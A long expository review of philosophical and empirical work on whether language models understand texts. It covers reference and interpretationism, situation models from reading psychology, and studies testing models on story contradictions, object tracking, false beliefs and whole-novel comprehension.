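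This suggestion has a different weakness. If a woman lets a computer pick a random name for her new kitten, she makes it the kitten's name, because she knows which kitten she has in mind. The user who asked about a historical person had nobody in mind and left that choice to GPT-4. If GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it began to describe him, something inside it played much the same role as the woman's intention. If it hadn't, the name refers to whoever fits the description, if it refers to anyone. One could investigate this by restarting the conversation many times from the same early point and asking each time who the person is. Different answers would suggest that GPT-4 had not yet chosen.

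### The frog that croaks "rain"

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the bibliotechnist's best hope. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of meaning have centred too much on human beings, and that dealing with AI systems shows how to improve them. In their theory, the right interpretation of a system's output is the one that would give its interpreter the most knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar rule to choose a useful interpretation of words they consider meaningless, whereas Cappelen and Dever think their rule determines what the words mean.

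This easily explains the Marion Starlight case. A reader learns several true things by taking the name to refer to Robespierre, but acquires mostly false beliefs by taking it to refer to Napoleon. It also explains why the wind's writing means nothing, since the wind is too random for anyone to learn from it.

As a counterexample to Cappelen and Dever's theory, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a species of frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like "rain" to English speakers. A listener could use the croak to predict the weather, so the theory seems to imply that the croak is a word that means rain, which is hard to believe.

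The obvious repair is to require that the sounds or marks come from English. A model writes "executed" and "Committee" because English speakers did, whereas the frog's croak resembles an English word by coincidence. Derivative meaning would then account for the old words in GPT-4's sentences, and the reader would use them to work out the new name. This is probably the best version of bibliotechnism available, though it gives up the idea that everything in the model's text gets its meaning by copying.

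A bibliotechnist can also deny that the new name refers to anyone, while still accepting that most of a model's text has derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view. Its drawback is that a user who guesses "Danton" would be neither right nor wrong. A more drastic option is to say that a model's text means something only in the way that smoke means fire. Anyone who takes this option has to explain what the text is a sign of and how such a sign could introduce a name.

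### Explaining behaviour by beliefs

If GPT-4 has intentions, a name it invents can refer in the same way as a name a person invents. On a standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to somebody, and GPT-4 would have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald support this explanation with interpretationism, the theory that whether a system has beliefs and intentions depends on how well they explain its behaviour. They trace the theory to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

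They use three criteria for a good explanation. It should be accurate, meaning its predictions are mostly right. It should have power, meaning it makes predictions in a wide range of situations that we can describe independently. And it should be tractable, meaning we can work out the predictions easily. An explanation can make up for weakness on one criterion with strength on the others.

If a friend buys a coffee, her desire for coffee is a good explanation, because it lets us predict that she will stop after several cups and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to find out whether she wants a coffee. Desire is a poor explanation of why an apple falls. The idea that the apple wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it doesn't help us predict the fall, because we can't tell when the apple will want to reach the ground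 except by seeing it fall, and gravity explains the fall much better.

Lederman and Mahowald apply this to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining these answers fully in terms of its weights would be correct but unwieldy. We can explain them much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. This explanation can work even when the model makes something up. If it wrongly says that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, the explanation would fail. If this happened on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

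Interpretationists don't think a system has beliefs just because people think it does. Suppose ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, and that person sincerely explained its replies by its beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald say this would be a mistake, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its replies more accurately, including its blunders. The lookup-table explanation is also easy to use, while no equally simple explanation is available for a large language model.

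They conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is modest because it depends on the judgement that "Marion Starlight" really refers to Robespierre. Anyone who thinks that readers merely pretend the model's words have meaning will reject that judgement. The case from Lu and similar examples don't depend on that judgement.

Lederman and Mahowald make no claims about consciousness, sentience or intelligence, and under interpretationism a system can have beliefs without any of them. They point out that many theories credit rabbits, spiders and fish with beliefs, though few people fear superintelligence in such animals.

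### Is good explanation enough?

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* contrasts interpretationism with two main rivals. One starts from conscious experience, and the other from causal relations that carry information about the world, as in Dretske's theory. Supporters of either can agree that it is useful to explain a model's answers by attributing beliefs to it and still deny that it has any, because they think beliefs depend on something besides a pattern in behaviour.

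Block's table of conversations illustrates their worry about interpretationism. Its replies are as sensible as Aunt Bertha's, and the easiest way to predict them is to suppose that it believes what she believes. Interpretationism therefore seems to imply that a machine that only looks up its replies has beliefs. An interpretationist could answer that the beliefs behind the replies are the programmers', since they decided what Aunt Bertha would say. But that answer depends on how the machine came to produce its replies, so anyone who gives it concedes that behaviour alone does not settle whether the machine has beliefs.

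Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how a person and a model produce an answer. They imagine asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and says so because she wants to answer truthfully. A model, they say, only calculates how likely various tokens are, and has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. The blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* replies with much the same point about neurons that the Churchlands made against Searle. This reply leaves open whether the whole calculation serves the same function as Sita's memory of the train.

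Even by interpretationism's own criteria, the belief explanation has a competitor, which is that the model writes whatever a person would be likely to write at that point. Lederman and Mahowald do not discuss this alternative at length, and mainly compare the belief explanation with an account of the network's weights. The alternative is just as easy to use as the belief explanation. People who describe French history professors mention office hours, so the model will too. It also explains why a model will argue that the earth is flat when a user asks for a speech by someone who thinks so, although a defender of the belief explanation can say that the model is playing a part.

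The two explanations predict different answers when a user asks a question that people often get wrong. A system that only imitated what people write should often repeat the popular mistake, while one that has true beliefs and aims to share them should correct it. Base models often repeat the mistake, and competent chat models usually correct it. By Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria, the case for beliefs is therefore stronger for chat models than for the base models they are built from.

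## Short stories: models tested against human readers

A chat model that corrects a popular mistake has learned something about the world. To follow a story, a reader also has to keep track of facts that are true only in that story, such as where a character left her umbrella. Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how people do this, and some researchers now give the same kinds of stories to language models.

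### What readers build from a text

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant forming a mental representation of the text itself. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes how two 1983 books changed this view, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Both argued that readers also represent the situation the text describes. The term "situation model" comes from van Dijk and Kintsch.

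In a 1972 experiment, people heard that three turtles were resting on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later, many thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log. When the turtles were beside the log instead, people rarely made this mistake, although the change from "them" to "it" was the same. People seem to have remembered the layout better than the words.

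A situation model can include who is involved, where and when things happen, what causes them and what people want. It represents one particular lunch, for example, while one of Schank's scripts represents restaurant visits in general, and readers can use the script to help build the model. Background knowledge makes a large difference. In one study, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54 percent of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little about soccer recalled 42 percent.

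To understand a text, a reader needs more than a connection between each sentence and the one before it. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a text about a Danish fishmonger called Anders, who gets into a fight, has a cousin in prison and once lived in Italy. His wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence is linked to the previous one, but a reader still has no idea at the end what is going on.

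### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

In 1993, Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published a way to test whether readers keep a situation model up to date. In one of their stories, Mary is a strict vegetarian. Several sentences later, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers spend longer on that sentence than those who read a version with no earlier conflict. The sentence makes sense on its own, so the delay suggests readers connected it with what they had read about Mary's diet.

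O'Brien later developed a theory of this process with Anne Cook, building on Kintsch's work. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) explains that in this theory a new sentence automatically activates related information in memory. The reader then links the two and checks whether they fit. The check works by simple pattern matching and may miss deeper relations. On this theory, pattern matching is an ordinary part of human reading, though people often contrast language models with human readers by saying that the models "only match patterns".

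Readers can slow down at a contradiction they don't notice. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, confirmed that people read contradictory sentences more slowly. But when asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the story, people overlooked almost half of the contradictions. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately for the contradictory stories as for the consistent ones, so they apparently had the information they needed but had not noticed the conflict.

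Frick and Schüler found much the same with 180 people and 20 stories. In one story, two old men in a park watch a card game, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Readers judged each sentence as they read it. They missed 42 to 44 percent of the contradictions and wrongly objected to only 4 or 5 percent of the corresponding consistent sentences. Adding a picture of the card game didn't help.

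### Giving the stories to language models

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tried the contradiction method on six language models. The researchers used 25 pairs of stories, 18 from earlier research with human readers and seven that they wrote with help from Claude. In one version of Mary's story she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she has never worried about her diet. The introduction, the sentence about the cheeseburger and the ending are the same in both versions.

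They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a sentence of *n* tokens that follows a context *c*, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(token*ᵢ* | *c*, token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In every model, the cheeseburger sentence and others like it had a higher average perplexity in the contradictory versions, which roughly corresponds to people's slower reading.

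The researchers then trained probes to identify which version of a story a model had read, based on the model's internal activity. They tried this at the end of the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. Finally, they used 30 variations of a prompt to ask the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe accuracy, critical sentence (%) | Probe accuracy, end of story (%) | Rating, consistent version | Rating, contradictory version |
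|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 67 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 82 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 68 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 82 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85 | 60 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84 | 63 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes did well at the critical sentence, but four of the six models rated the two versions less than a point apart. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not help. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before answering, which did not reliably help either. For example, Qwen3 8B treated it as suspicious that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

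De Langis and colleagues conclude that these models lack a robust way to monitor coherence. But the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples and pointed them at the right sentence, which gave them an advantage over the models' ratings. The probes' lower accuracy at the end of the story does not prove that the model has lost the information, because attention may still let it retrieve what it computed earlier.

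The study also has no human coherence ratings to compare with the models'. It compares the models with people's reading times, but Singer and colleagues found that people can slow down at a contradiction and still call the sentence consistent. Seven of Frick and Schüler's 180 participants marked every sentence as consistent, so even Qwen2.5 7B's nearly identical ratings resemble some people's responses, though those seven may have made little effort.

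### Broken settings and broken traits

Some of the stories contradict their setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. Others contradict a character trait, as when Kim, who loves dogs, sees one and hides. De Langis and colleagues report that the models were more sensitive to contradictions of setting than of character, whereas human readers showed no such difference. They suggest that a model can use its general knowledge of deserts, but can learn that Kim loves dogs only from the story. If so, the models relied less on a situation model than people do.

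The evidence for this contrast is weak. The researchers compared how long people spent on the critical sentences in the two kinds of story and found similar times, 1,968 milliseconds for settings and 1,914 for traits. This comparison doesn't show whether a contradiction slowed people down equally in both, and the human experiment had too little data to test that.

For the models, the result depends partly on how one measures the increase in perplexity. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, de Langis and colleagues list averages for the 18 original pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, a contradiction raised perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories and from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories. The absolute increase was much larger in the setting stories, but perplexity nearly doubled in both. The proportional increase was larger for setting stories in four of the six models and for trait stories in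 the other two. The probes did generally separate the setting stories better, but there were only ten setting stories and fifteen trait stories.

### When the story explains the cheeseburger

An event can be surprising without contradicting anything. To find out whether the probes had detected surprise or contradiction, the researchers used a third version of the stories. In Mary's story, her friend Joan had overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. With this explanation, the cheeseburger no longer contradicts the story.

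If a model's internal activity tracks coherence, a probe should easily distinguish the explained stories from the contradictory ones. Its accuracy was only 41 to 64 percent, where guessing would give 50. De Langis and colleagues infer that the models may register that an event is unexpected without having a situation model that the event violates.

But if the activity tracked only surprise, a probe should have distinguished the explained stories from the ordinary consistent ones. It could not do so either, with accuracies between 43 and 54 percent. Perhaps the explained stories fall in between, and a few dozen stories are too few to separate them from either group. Similarly, when people read, an explanation of this sort reduces the delay without removing it.

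### Where is the coin?

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested a more basic skill, keeping track of where things are. In one of their stories, Mia is tidying her room. She puts a pen into a small box, notices a coin in a drawer and moves it to a basket. There she finds a wallet, which she puts into the small box with the pen. The question is where the coin is now.

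The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. People typed the object's location in one task and chose between two locations in the other. Excluding anyone who scored below 50 percent on a task left 41 people for the typed task and 43 for the two-choice task. In the simplest stories, one object goes into one place, and in the hardest that people read, three objects move among three places. From the simplest stories to the hardest, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 65.0 percent for typed answers and from 89.0 to 76.0 percent for two-choice answers. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to have come more from the number of things to track than from the length of the text.

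Drożdż and Heilbron tested the models on the two-way choice by comparing the probabilities each model gave to two continuations, such as Mia later taking the coin from the basket or from the drawer. Among the Pythia base models, the smallest, with 70 million parameters, was right 53.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The model with 410 million parameters was about as accurate as people, and the one with 12 billion reached 89.6 percent. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100 percent at every level of complexity, including a fifth level that people did not attempt.

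Earlier researchers tested models with lists of instructions about numbered boxes, and found that models trained only on text failed even with 175 billion parameters. A model more than four hundred times smaller can apparently do a version of the task when it is written as a story. Failure on one test may therefore be due more to the test's design than to the model's lack of ability.

A model might also guess that a key is in a drawer because keys are often in drawers. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, so Mia might put away a "pothlard" instead of a postcard. In other stories she tidied up a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the original stories.

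This is good evidence that the models do not rely on associations between particular words. It is weaker evidence of a full situation model, because a simple rule would also work. In each sample story with a typed-answer question, the answer is the place that follows "to" or "into" in the last sentence where the character moves the object. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that the answers do not show which method a model uses. People could have used the same rule, but they were under time pressure, whereas a model has access to every word of the story through attention while it answers.

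### Why a model can pass one test and do badly on the other

Qwen2.5 72B was tested in both studies. It almost always gave the right location for the coin, yet it rated the contradictory stories 5.53 out of 7 for coherence on average. These results are compatible because a question about the coin identifies the fact to look for, while a model asked to rate a story has to notice unprompted that a sentence about lunch conflicts with an earlier one about Mary's diet. Singer and colleagues' readers also did much better when asked a direct question.

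The form of the answer also affects the results. Drożdż and Heilbron compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training improved typed answers by up to 52 percentage points but did not improve the two-way choice. The base models already had information about where things were but had not been trained to use it to answer questions. De Langis and colleagues' models were already instruction-tuned or reasoning models, but they may have had a similar problem converting the information they had into a number from 1 to 7.

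Besides, a vegetarian can order a cheeseburger, whereas a coin can't be in two places at once. Mary might have given up her diet, or be ordering for a friend. A reader who gives the story 5 out of 7 may have noticed the cheeseburger and decided that one odd sentence doesn't ruin an otherwise sensible story. Researchers could test whether the model noticed it by asking whether Mary did anything out of character.

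These experiments show one way language models differ from a printed page. A page can contain conflicting sentences about Mary's diet and her lunch without either affecting the other, whereas in a model the earlier sentence changes how it processes the later one. This is part of what psychologists mean by updating a situation model, and it is relevant to whether models understand what a story says, but not to whether they experience anything. People slow down at contradictions they don't consciously notice, so even in a human reader, registering a contradiction is not a sign of conscious awareness.

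### What David thinks about the wine

Following a story often means knowing that a character is mistaken. In a false-belief story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. A reader who understands the story expects David to look for the wine in the garage.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used 192 such stories, including ones in which David sees Marta move the wine. They tested models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families at many points during training. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to report where an object started and ended before it learned to predict where a mistaken character would look. One would expect this order if the second ability depends on the first.

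During the main phase of training, only the two larger OLMo 2 models did better than chance on false beliefs, and only when the last sentence began with something like "David thinks the wine is in the". When the sentence described David looking for the wine, they did worse than chance, although later training improved the largest model's answers. The word "thinks" also made the largest model less accurate when David had seen the wine being moved and was not mistaken. People often say "he thinks" about someone they believe is wrong, and the model may have learned this pattern.

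The researchers then asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is. Given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage. It also tended to name the wrong person when asked who had put the object in its first location. In this story, the model would predict that David will look in the garage but be unable to say that he put the wine there.

A person with a single coherent situation model probably wouldn't make that combination of mistakes. The results fit better with what Rivière and colleagues call a collection of overlapping sensitivities, some of which track the story quite well. The results apply only to the models tested, which had at most 13 billion parameters. Rivière and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Winnie Street and others. Its title reports that language models achieve adult human performance on more complicated tasks of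 this kind, such as reasoning about what one person thinks another believes.

### Removing a model's narrative representations

Probes can show that a model contains information about a story, but not that the model uses it. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for parts of three small models that are more active when a text is more story-like. They judged how story-like a text was by the prominence of its characters, the ordering of its events and the vividness of its world. They then switched those parts off to see what changed and, for comparison, switched off the same number of randomly chosen parts.

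The clearest effects came from switching off features, which are patterns that a separate program finds in a network's activity. With its narrative features switched off, Llama 3.1 8B wrote texts that scored 1.53 points lower on a five-point scale for the prominence of characters. Switching off random features lowered the score by only 0.06. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of texts, one written with narrative features off and the other with random features off, without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the text written with random features off to be more like a story. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the model normally wrote about someone swerving to avoid a car and falling off. With the features most closely tied to characters switched off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem.

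Removing narrative features made the models worse at reading stories as well as writing them. On a test that asks a model to choose the sensible ending for a four-sentence story in English, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points more than removing random features did, and that of Google's Gemma 2 2B by 9.1 points more. Answers to questions about people's blog stories also got somewhat worse, but answers to elementary science questions got no worse than they did when random features were removed.

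These models therefore use the features when processing stories, but it is less clear what the features represent. Automatically generated descriptions link some to emotions or physical spaces, but others to punctuation and the ends of sentences. A feature that responds to stories in general is also closer to a script than to a situation model. It may help a model identify a text as a story without representing that Ines's umbrella is at the bakery.

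### Newer models and harder stories

Most of these experiments use small or older models, partly because probing a model or switching off parts of it requires access to its internal activity, which companies rarely give for their best systems. Behavioural tests don't need this access, so they can include stronger models. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on detective cases in which most questions depend on clues from several locations. GPT-4.1 performed at about the human average, while GPT-5 matched the top 5 percent. Scores rose sharply when models trained to reason before answering appeared. De Langis and colleagues saw no such benefit, but their two reasoning models had only about 8 billion parameters each.

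GPT-5 is no longer the newest model, so an average reader is now a low standard for this kind of task. Detective stories also require more than remembering where somebody put a coin, because the reader has to combine facts that the text never brings together. A high score is good evidence that a model can do this, but, as with the coin, it doesn't show whether the model builds one connected picture of the case or looks up the relevant clues again for each question.

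Finding mistakes in a story may be harder than answering questions about it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models can detect plot holes, and measures human performance by having nine undergraduate English majors judge 50 stories. Drożdż and Heilbron cite it as evidence that even models much larger than their smallest ones fall short of people on subtler tasks. The models tested included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what today's best models can do.

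Models also make such mistakes in their own stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) reports that models writing stories of up to tens of thousands of words often contradict facts, character traits or rules they established earlier. Human novelists do this too. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second, but readers don't take this as evidence that he had no understanding of the character.

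## Reading a whole novel

A situation model covers only part of what reading a whole novel requires. A reader who can follow the examples about Mary's lunch and Ines's trip to the bakery may still get lost in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The novel is more than a thousand pages long, and the Count's revenge in Paris makes sense only to someone who remembers what a few men did to him in Marseille when he was a young sailor. The reader, living nearly two centuries later, also has to work out much that Alexandre Dumas leaves unsaid and decide whether the revenge is just.

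### What the reader supplies

Umberto Eco, the Italian novelist and theorist of signs, called a text a lazy machine because it leaves much of the work to its reader. In *The Role of the Reader* (1979), he described this work as applying a series of codes, which are shared rules and habits for getting from words to content.

The simplest code is a basic dictionary, from which the reader knows that an umbrella keeps off rain. Rules of co-reference connect "she" with Ines. Readers also choose meanings that suit the surrounding text and the circumstances. A note on the bakery door that reads "Back in five minutes" is useful only to someone who knows roughly when the baker put it up. Conventions of style shape what readers expect, so a talking umbrella would not be very surprising if the paragraph about Ines began "Once upon a time". Readers also draw on their knowledge of everyday situations,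 much as Schank's programs used scripts, and on other books. *Don Quixote* is funnier to someone who knows how knights behave in romances.

Eco thought a dictionary could not hold all this, so he used the term "encyclopedia" for a culture's shared knowledge. An author writes for an imagined reader who has the knowledge needed to understand the text. Eco called this reader the Model Reader, a term unrelated to language models.

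A language model should do well by Eco's standard on the encyclopedia, since people have written so much of it down. The circumstances are harder for it. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes a word's co-text, the text around it, from its context, which includes the world in which people use it. Durt argues that a model has only co-text and therefore doesn't understand meaning, but can compensate remarkably well for the missing context because its training text came from people who had it. The argument is stronger for the note on the door than for a novel. No living reader has seen Marseille in 1815, so everyone who reads Dumas today depends on other texts for much of the context, though readers can also draw on their own experience of seeing a harbour or being afraid of someone.

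In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, Cameron (2026) tested how well models recognise one text inside another by using several of them to look for echoes of the King James Bible in Cormac McCarthy's twelve novels. One such echo is in *Stella Maris*, where one speaker lists language, art and mathematics, and the other supposes that "the greatest of these" is mathematics, which is what St Paul says of charity. The system found 296 allusions, and Cameron could find no earlier mention of 234 of them. The other 62 were among the 115 that critics had already documented. The system missed the rest of those 115 mostly because an earlier step, which matched rare words, never passed the relevant passages to a model.

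The models might have learned about these allusions from critics. To check, Cameron gave three models 13 short passages. Four were imitations of McCarthy that another model had written minutes earlier, with biblical echoes planted in them. All three models found all four echoes. GPT-5 also noticed that one imitation gave sparrows the numbered hairs that belong to people in the Gospel of Matthew. Critics connect the clocks stopping at 1:17 in *The Road* with Revelation 1:17, but two models missed that allusion and the third mentioned it only tentatively.

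Cameron concludes that the models were comparing texts, not recalling criticism. The planted echoes show that a model can spot an allusion no critic has discussed, but they come from well-known verses and share words with them, so they were probably easier to spot than a time on a clock. The models knew the Bible from their training, but a person who catches an allusion also relies on having met the original.

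### The reader's place in history

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that a reader's starting point matters as much as her knowledge. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that every reader comes to a text with assumptions from her language, upbringing and time, and could not begin to read without them. He called these assumptions prejudices, but did not mean that they are all bad. They make up her horizon, which is what she can see from where she stands. The text also has a horizon, and Gadamer called understanding a fusion of the two.

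Someone who opens *Pride and Prejudice* today may think Mrs Bennet merely silly for worrying so much about marrying off her daughters. Then the reader learns that a distant cousin will inherit the house and that the daughters have almost no respectable way to earn a living. The worry now looks reasonable, and the reader may notice that her own assumption that women can support themselves is fairly recent. Two centuries of critics and adaptations had probably also shaped what she expected of Mr Darcy before she opened the book. Gadamer wanted readers to be aware of this influence, although he thought they could never fully escape it.

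A model also approaches a book with something like expectations. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a model's training data as a "distorted analogue" of the history that shapes a human reader. These expectations consist of statistical patterns in what people have written, and some languages and groups influence them far more than others.

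Critics think the analogy fails. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) reports Pinell's argument that language models lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community to talk with and a historical tradition. Pinell follows Gadamer in holding that language is how people engage with the world and pass on a tradition. Whether models genuinely understand is the question here, so the argument can't assume that they don't. The lack of a tradition is also debatable, because a model's training text contains much of what earlier generations handed down. A critic can reply that a library contains it too, and that belonging to a tradition means having been brought up in it.

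Razeghi also describes more favourable views. Truman calls language models "digital hermeneuts", or interpreters, because they compress huge bodies of writing into webs of association. Vromen thinks that next-word prediction captures how a word's meaning depends on other words. Razeghi doesn't adopt Truman's label and reserves "understanding" for people with a place in history. This choice about how to use the word leaves open what a model can do with a novel.

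A model can change its interpretation. If someone points out the inheritance, it can take back what it wrote about Mrs Bennet. But its weights stay the same, and unless the system stores a record, the next conversation will start without the correction. A model will also read the novel as a feminist critic and then as a Victorian clergyman if a user asks it to. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) treats such approaches as constraints that make interpretation manageable by limiting which features to consider. For Gadamer, however, a reader can't take up and drop a standpoint at will. Her standpoint includes beliefs she would have to give up if the book persuaded her, and it is doubtful that a model has anything comparable to lose.

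### A past for the Abbé Faria

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) ask whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel. Two of their examples concern the Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner who educates the hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In one, Faria joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa and secretly studies an Indian medical text, which later makes him an expert on poisons. This doesn't fit, because he never shows such expertise in the novel. In the other, he enters the University of Bologna at twelve and astonishes scholars by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript. Dumas never mentions this, but it counts as consistent because it suits Faria and contradicts nothing in the novel.

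Language models wrote the backstories, and four people who knew the books well judged 795 of them, covering 40 characters in 13 novels. Yu and colleagues report that 88 percent of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. This matches the share that remains after removing the 94 backstories that a single detail contradicts:

(795 − 94) / 795 ≈ 0.88

The 88 percent therefore seems to include every backstory that fits. That is reasonable, since no single passage can show that a backstory fits the whole novel. But a model can answer "consistent" without checking any passage and be right 55 percent of the time.

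Three other people, who also knew the books, judged 100 of the items. For the strongest systems, the researchers checked by hand whether the answers were right and the reasons sound.

| Reader | Source | Correct answers (%) | Sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The novel | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory | 69 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory | 65 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extracts from the novel | 66 | 47 |
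| OpenAI DeepResearch | The web | 63 | 51 |

The models often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a high score on a yes-or-no test can hide a good deal of misunderstanding. For example, a model that rejected the Goa story because it thought no Jesuit had ever been there would be right about Faria for a false reason. Yu and colleagues put the gap in reasoning between people and models at over 30 percentage points, although it was 28 for DeepResearch, a service that searches the web and writes reports.

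None of the systems had the whole novel, so the comparison was uneven. They relied on what they had retained from training, on 40 short extracts picked out by a search program, or on web pages. It is hard to tell from extracts that Faria *never* shows any knowledge of poisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them than without. The results are good evidence that the models of 2025 could not do this task from fragments and memory, but they don't show how well a model reasons about a novel when it has the full text.

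### Books the model already knows

Jane Austen's novels are widely available online, along with summaries, study guides and criticism. When a model explains why Elizabeth Bennet refuses Mr Darcy's first proposal, it may be working from the text it was given or repeating what it learned from students' essays. This is a bigger problem with novels than with the short stories psychologists write for experiments, because those stories have no published criticism for a model to learn from.

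In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how often language models can answer questions about a novel without being given the text. They used a language model to generate 11,584 questions about 103 novels, with help from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. They dropped questions with doubtful answers and ones that few people would ask. They then tested four leading models on the rest without the books, and removed every question that any of the four got right. This left 1,124 questions, and most of the others were removed in this last step. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7 percent without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6 percent with the whole book, so nearly all of that score must have come from the text it received.

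Other researchers use books too new to be in a model's training data. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, chose 16 novels, most published after January 2025. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, captured main themes better than fine details and did better on questions about the plot than on questions about deeper meaning. However, later models may be trained on the same books. Yu and colleagues point out that an earlier test also used recent novels to avoid this problem, and that later models have largely mastered its public portion. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better reading and how much from such training.

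Invented material stays useful for testing longer. The backstories in PRELUDE were new even though the novels were famous, and DeepResearch's low score suggests that the answers were not on the web. Researchers can also change the text itself. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes CL-Bench, a test for which experts wrote complete legal systems for fictional countries and altered historical events and scientific definitions. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks without the text.

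One could do the same with a novel by editing *Pride and Prejudice* so that Elizabeth accepts the first proposal. A model that still answered "she refuses him" would be answering from memory. The editor would have to rewrite much of the book, though, because most of what follows depends on her refusal. A person who loved the original might also make the same mistake.

Gadamer treats knowing what earlier readers thought of a book as a normal part of reading it. A scholar would not read Austen better for having read no criticism of her. A model's knowledge of criticism is a problem only for testers, who can't tell from one good answer how much of it came from the critics and how much from the novel. A model can know the critics and also read the text closely, and the tests with new or altered material show that models use the text they receive.

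### The whole book at once

The context window is the amount of text that a model can process at once. Several models now have windows large enough for almost any novel, but a model may not make good use of a book that fits. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Attention Flows* by comparing plot summaries, assuming that a summary shows what its writer found important. They asked nine models to summarise each of 150 novels that have summaries on Wikipedia, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. Another model then matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it described.

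The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models concentrated on the endings. The average sentence in a human summary referred to a point 54 percent of the way through the book, compared with 57 percent for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This small difference comes mostly from a cluster of sentences about the final chapters. Surprisingly, the models' coverage was less like people's when they had the full text. But without the text, almost a quarter of their sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5 to 7 percent when they had it.

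Hicke and colleagues see the emphasis on endings as a sign that models engage with long texts differently from people. This emphasis may be a weakness, but a summary of a detective novel should spend some time on the solution to the crime. Wikipedia's summaries are also an odd standard, since several people write each one and can reread the book whenever they like. GPT 5.4 left out fewer chapters than the human writers, 17 percent compared with 22 percent, although its summaries were longer.

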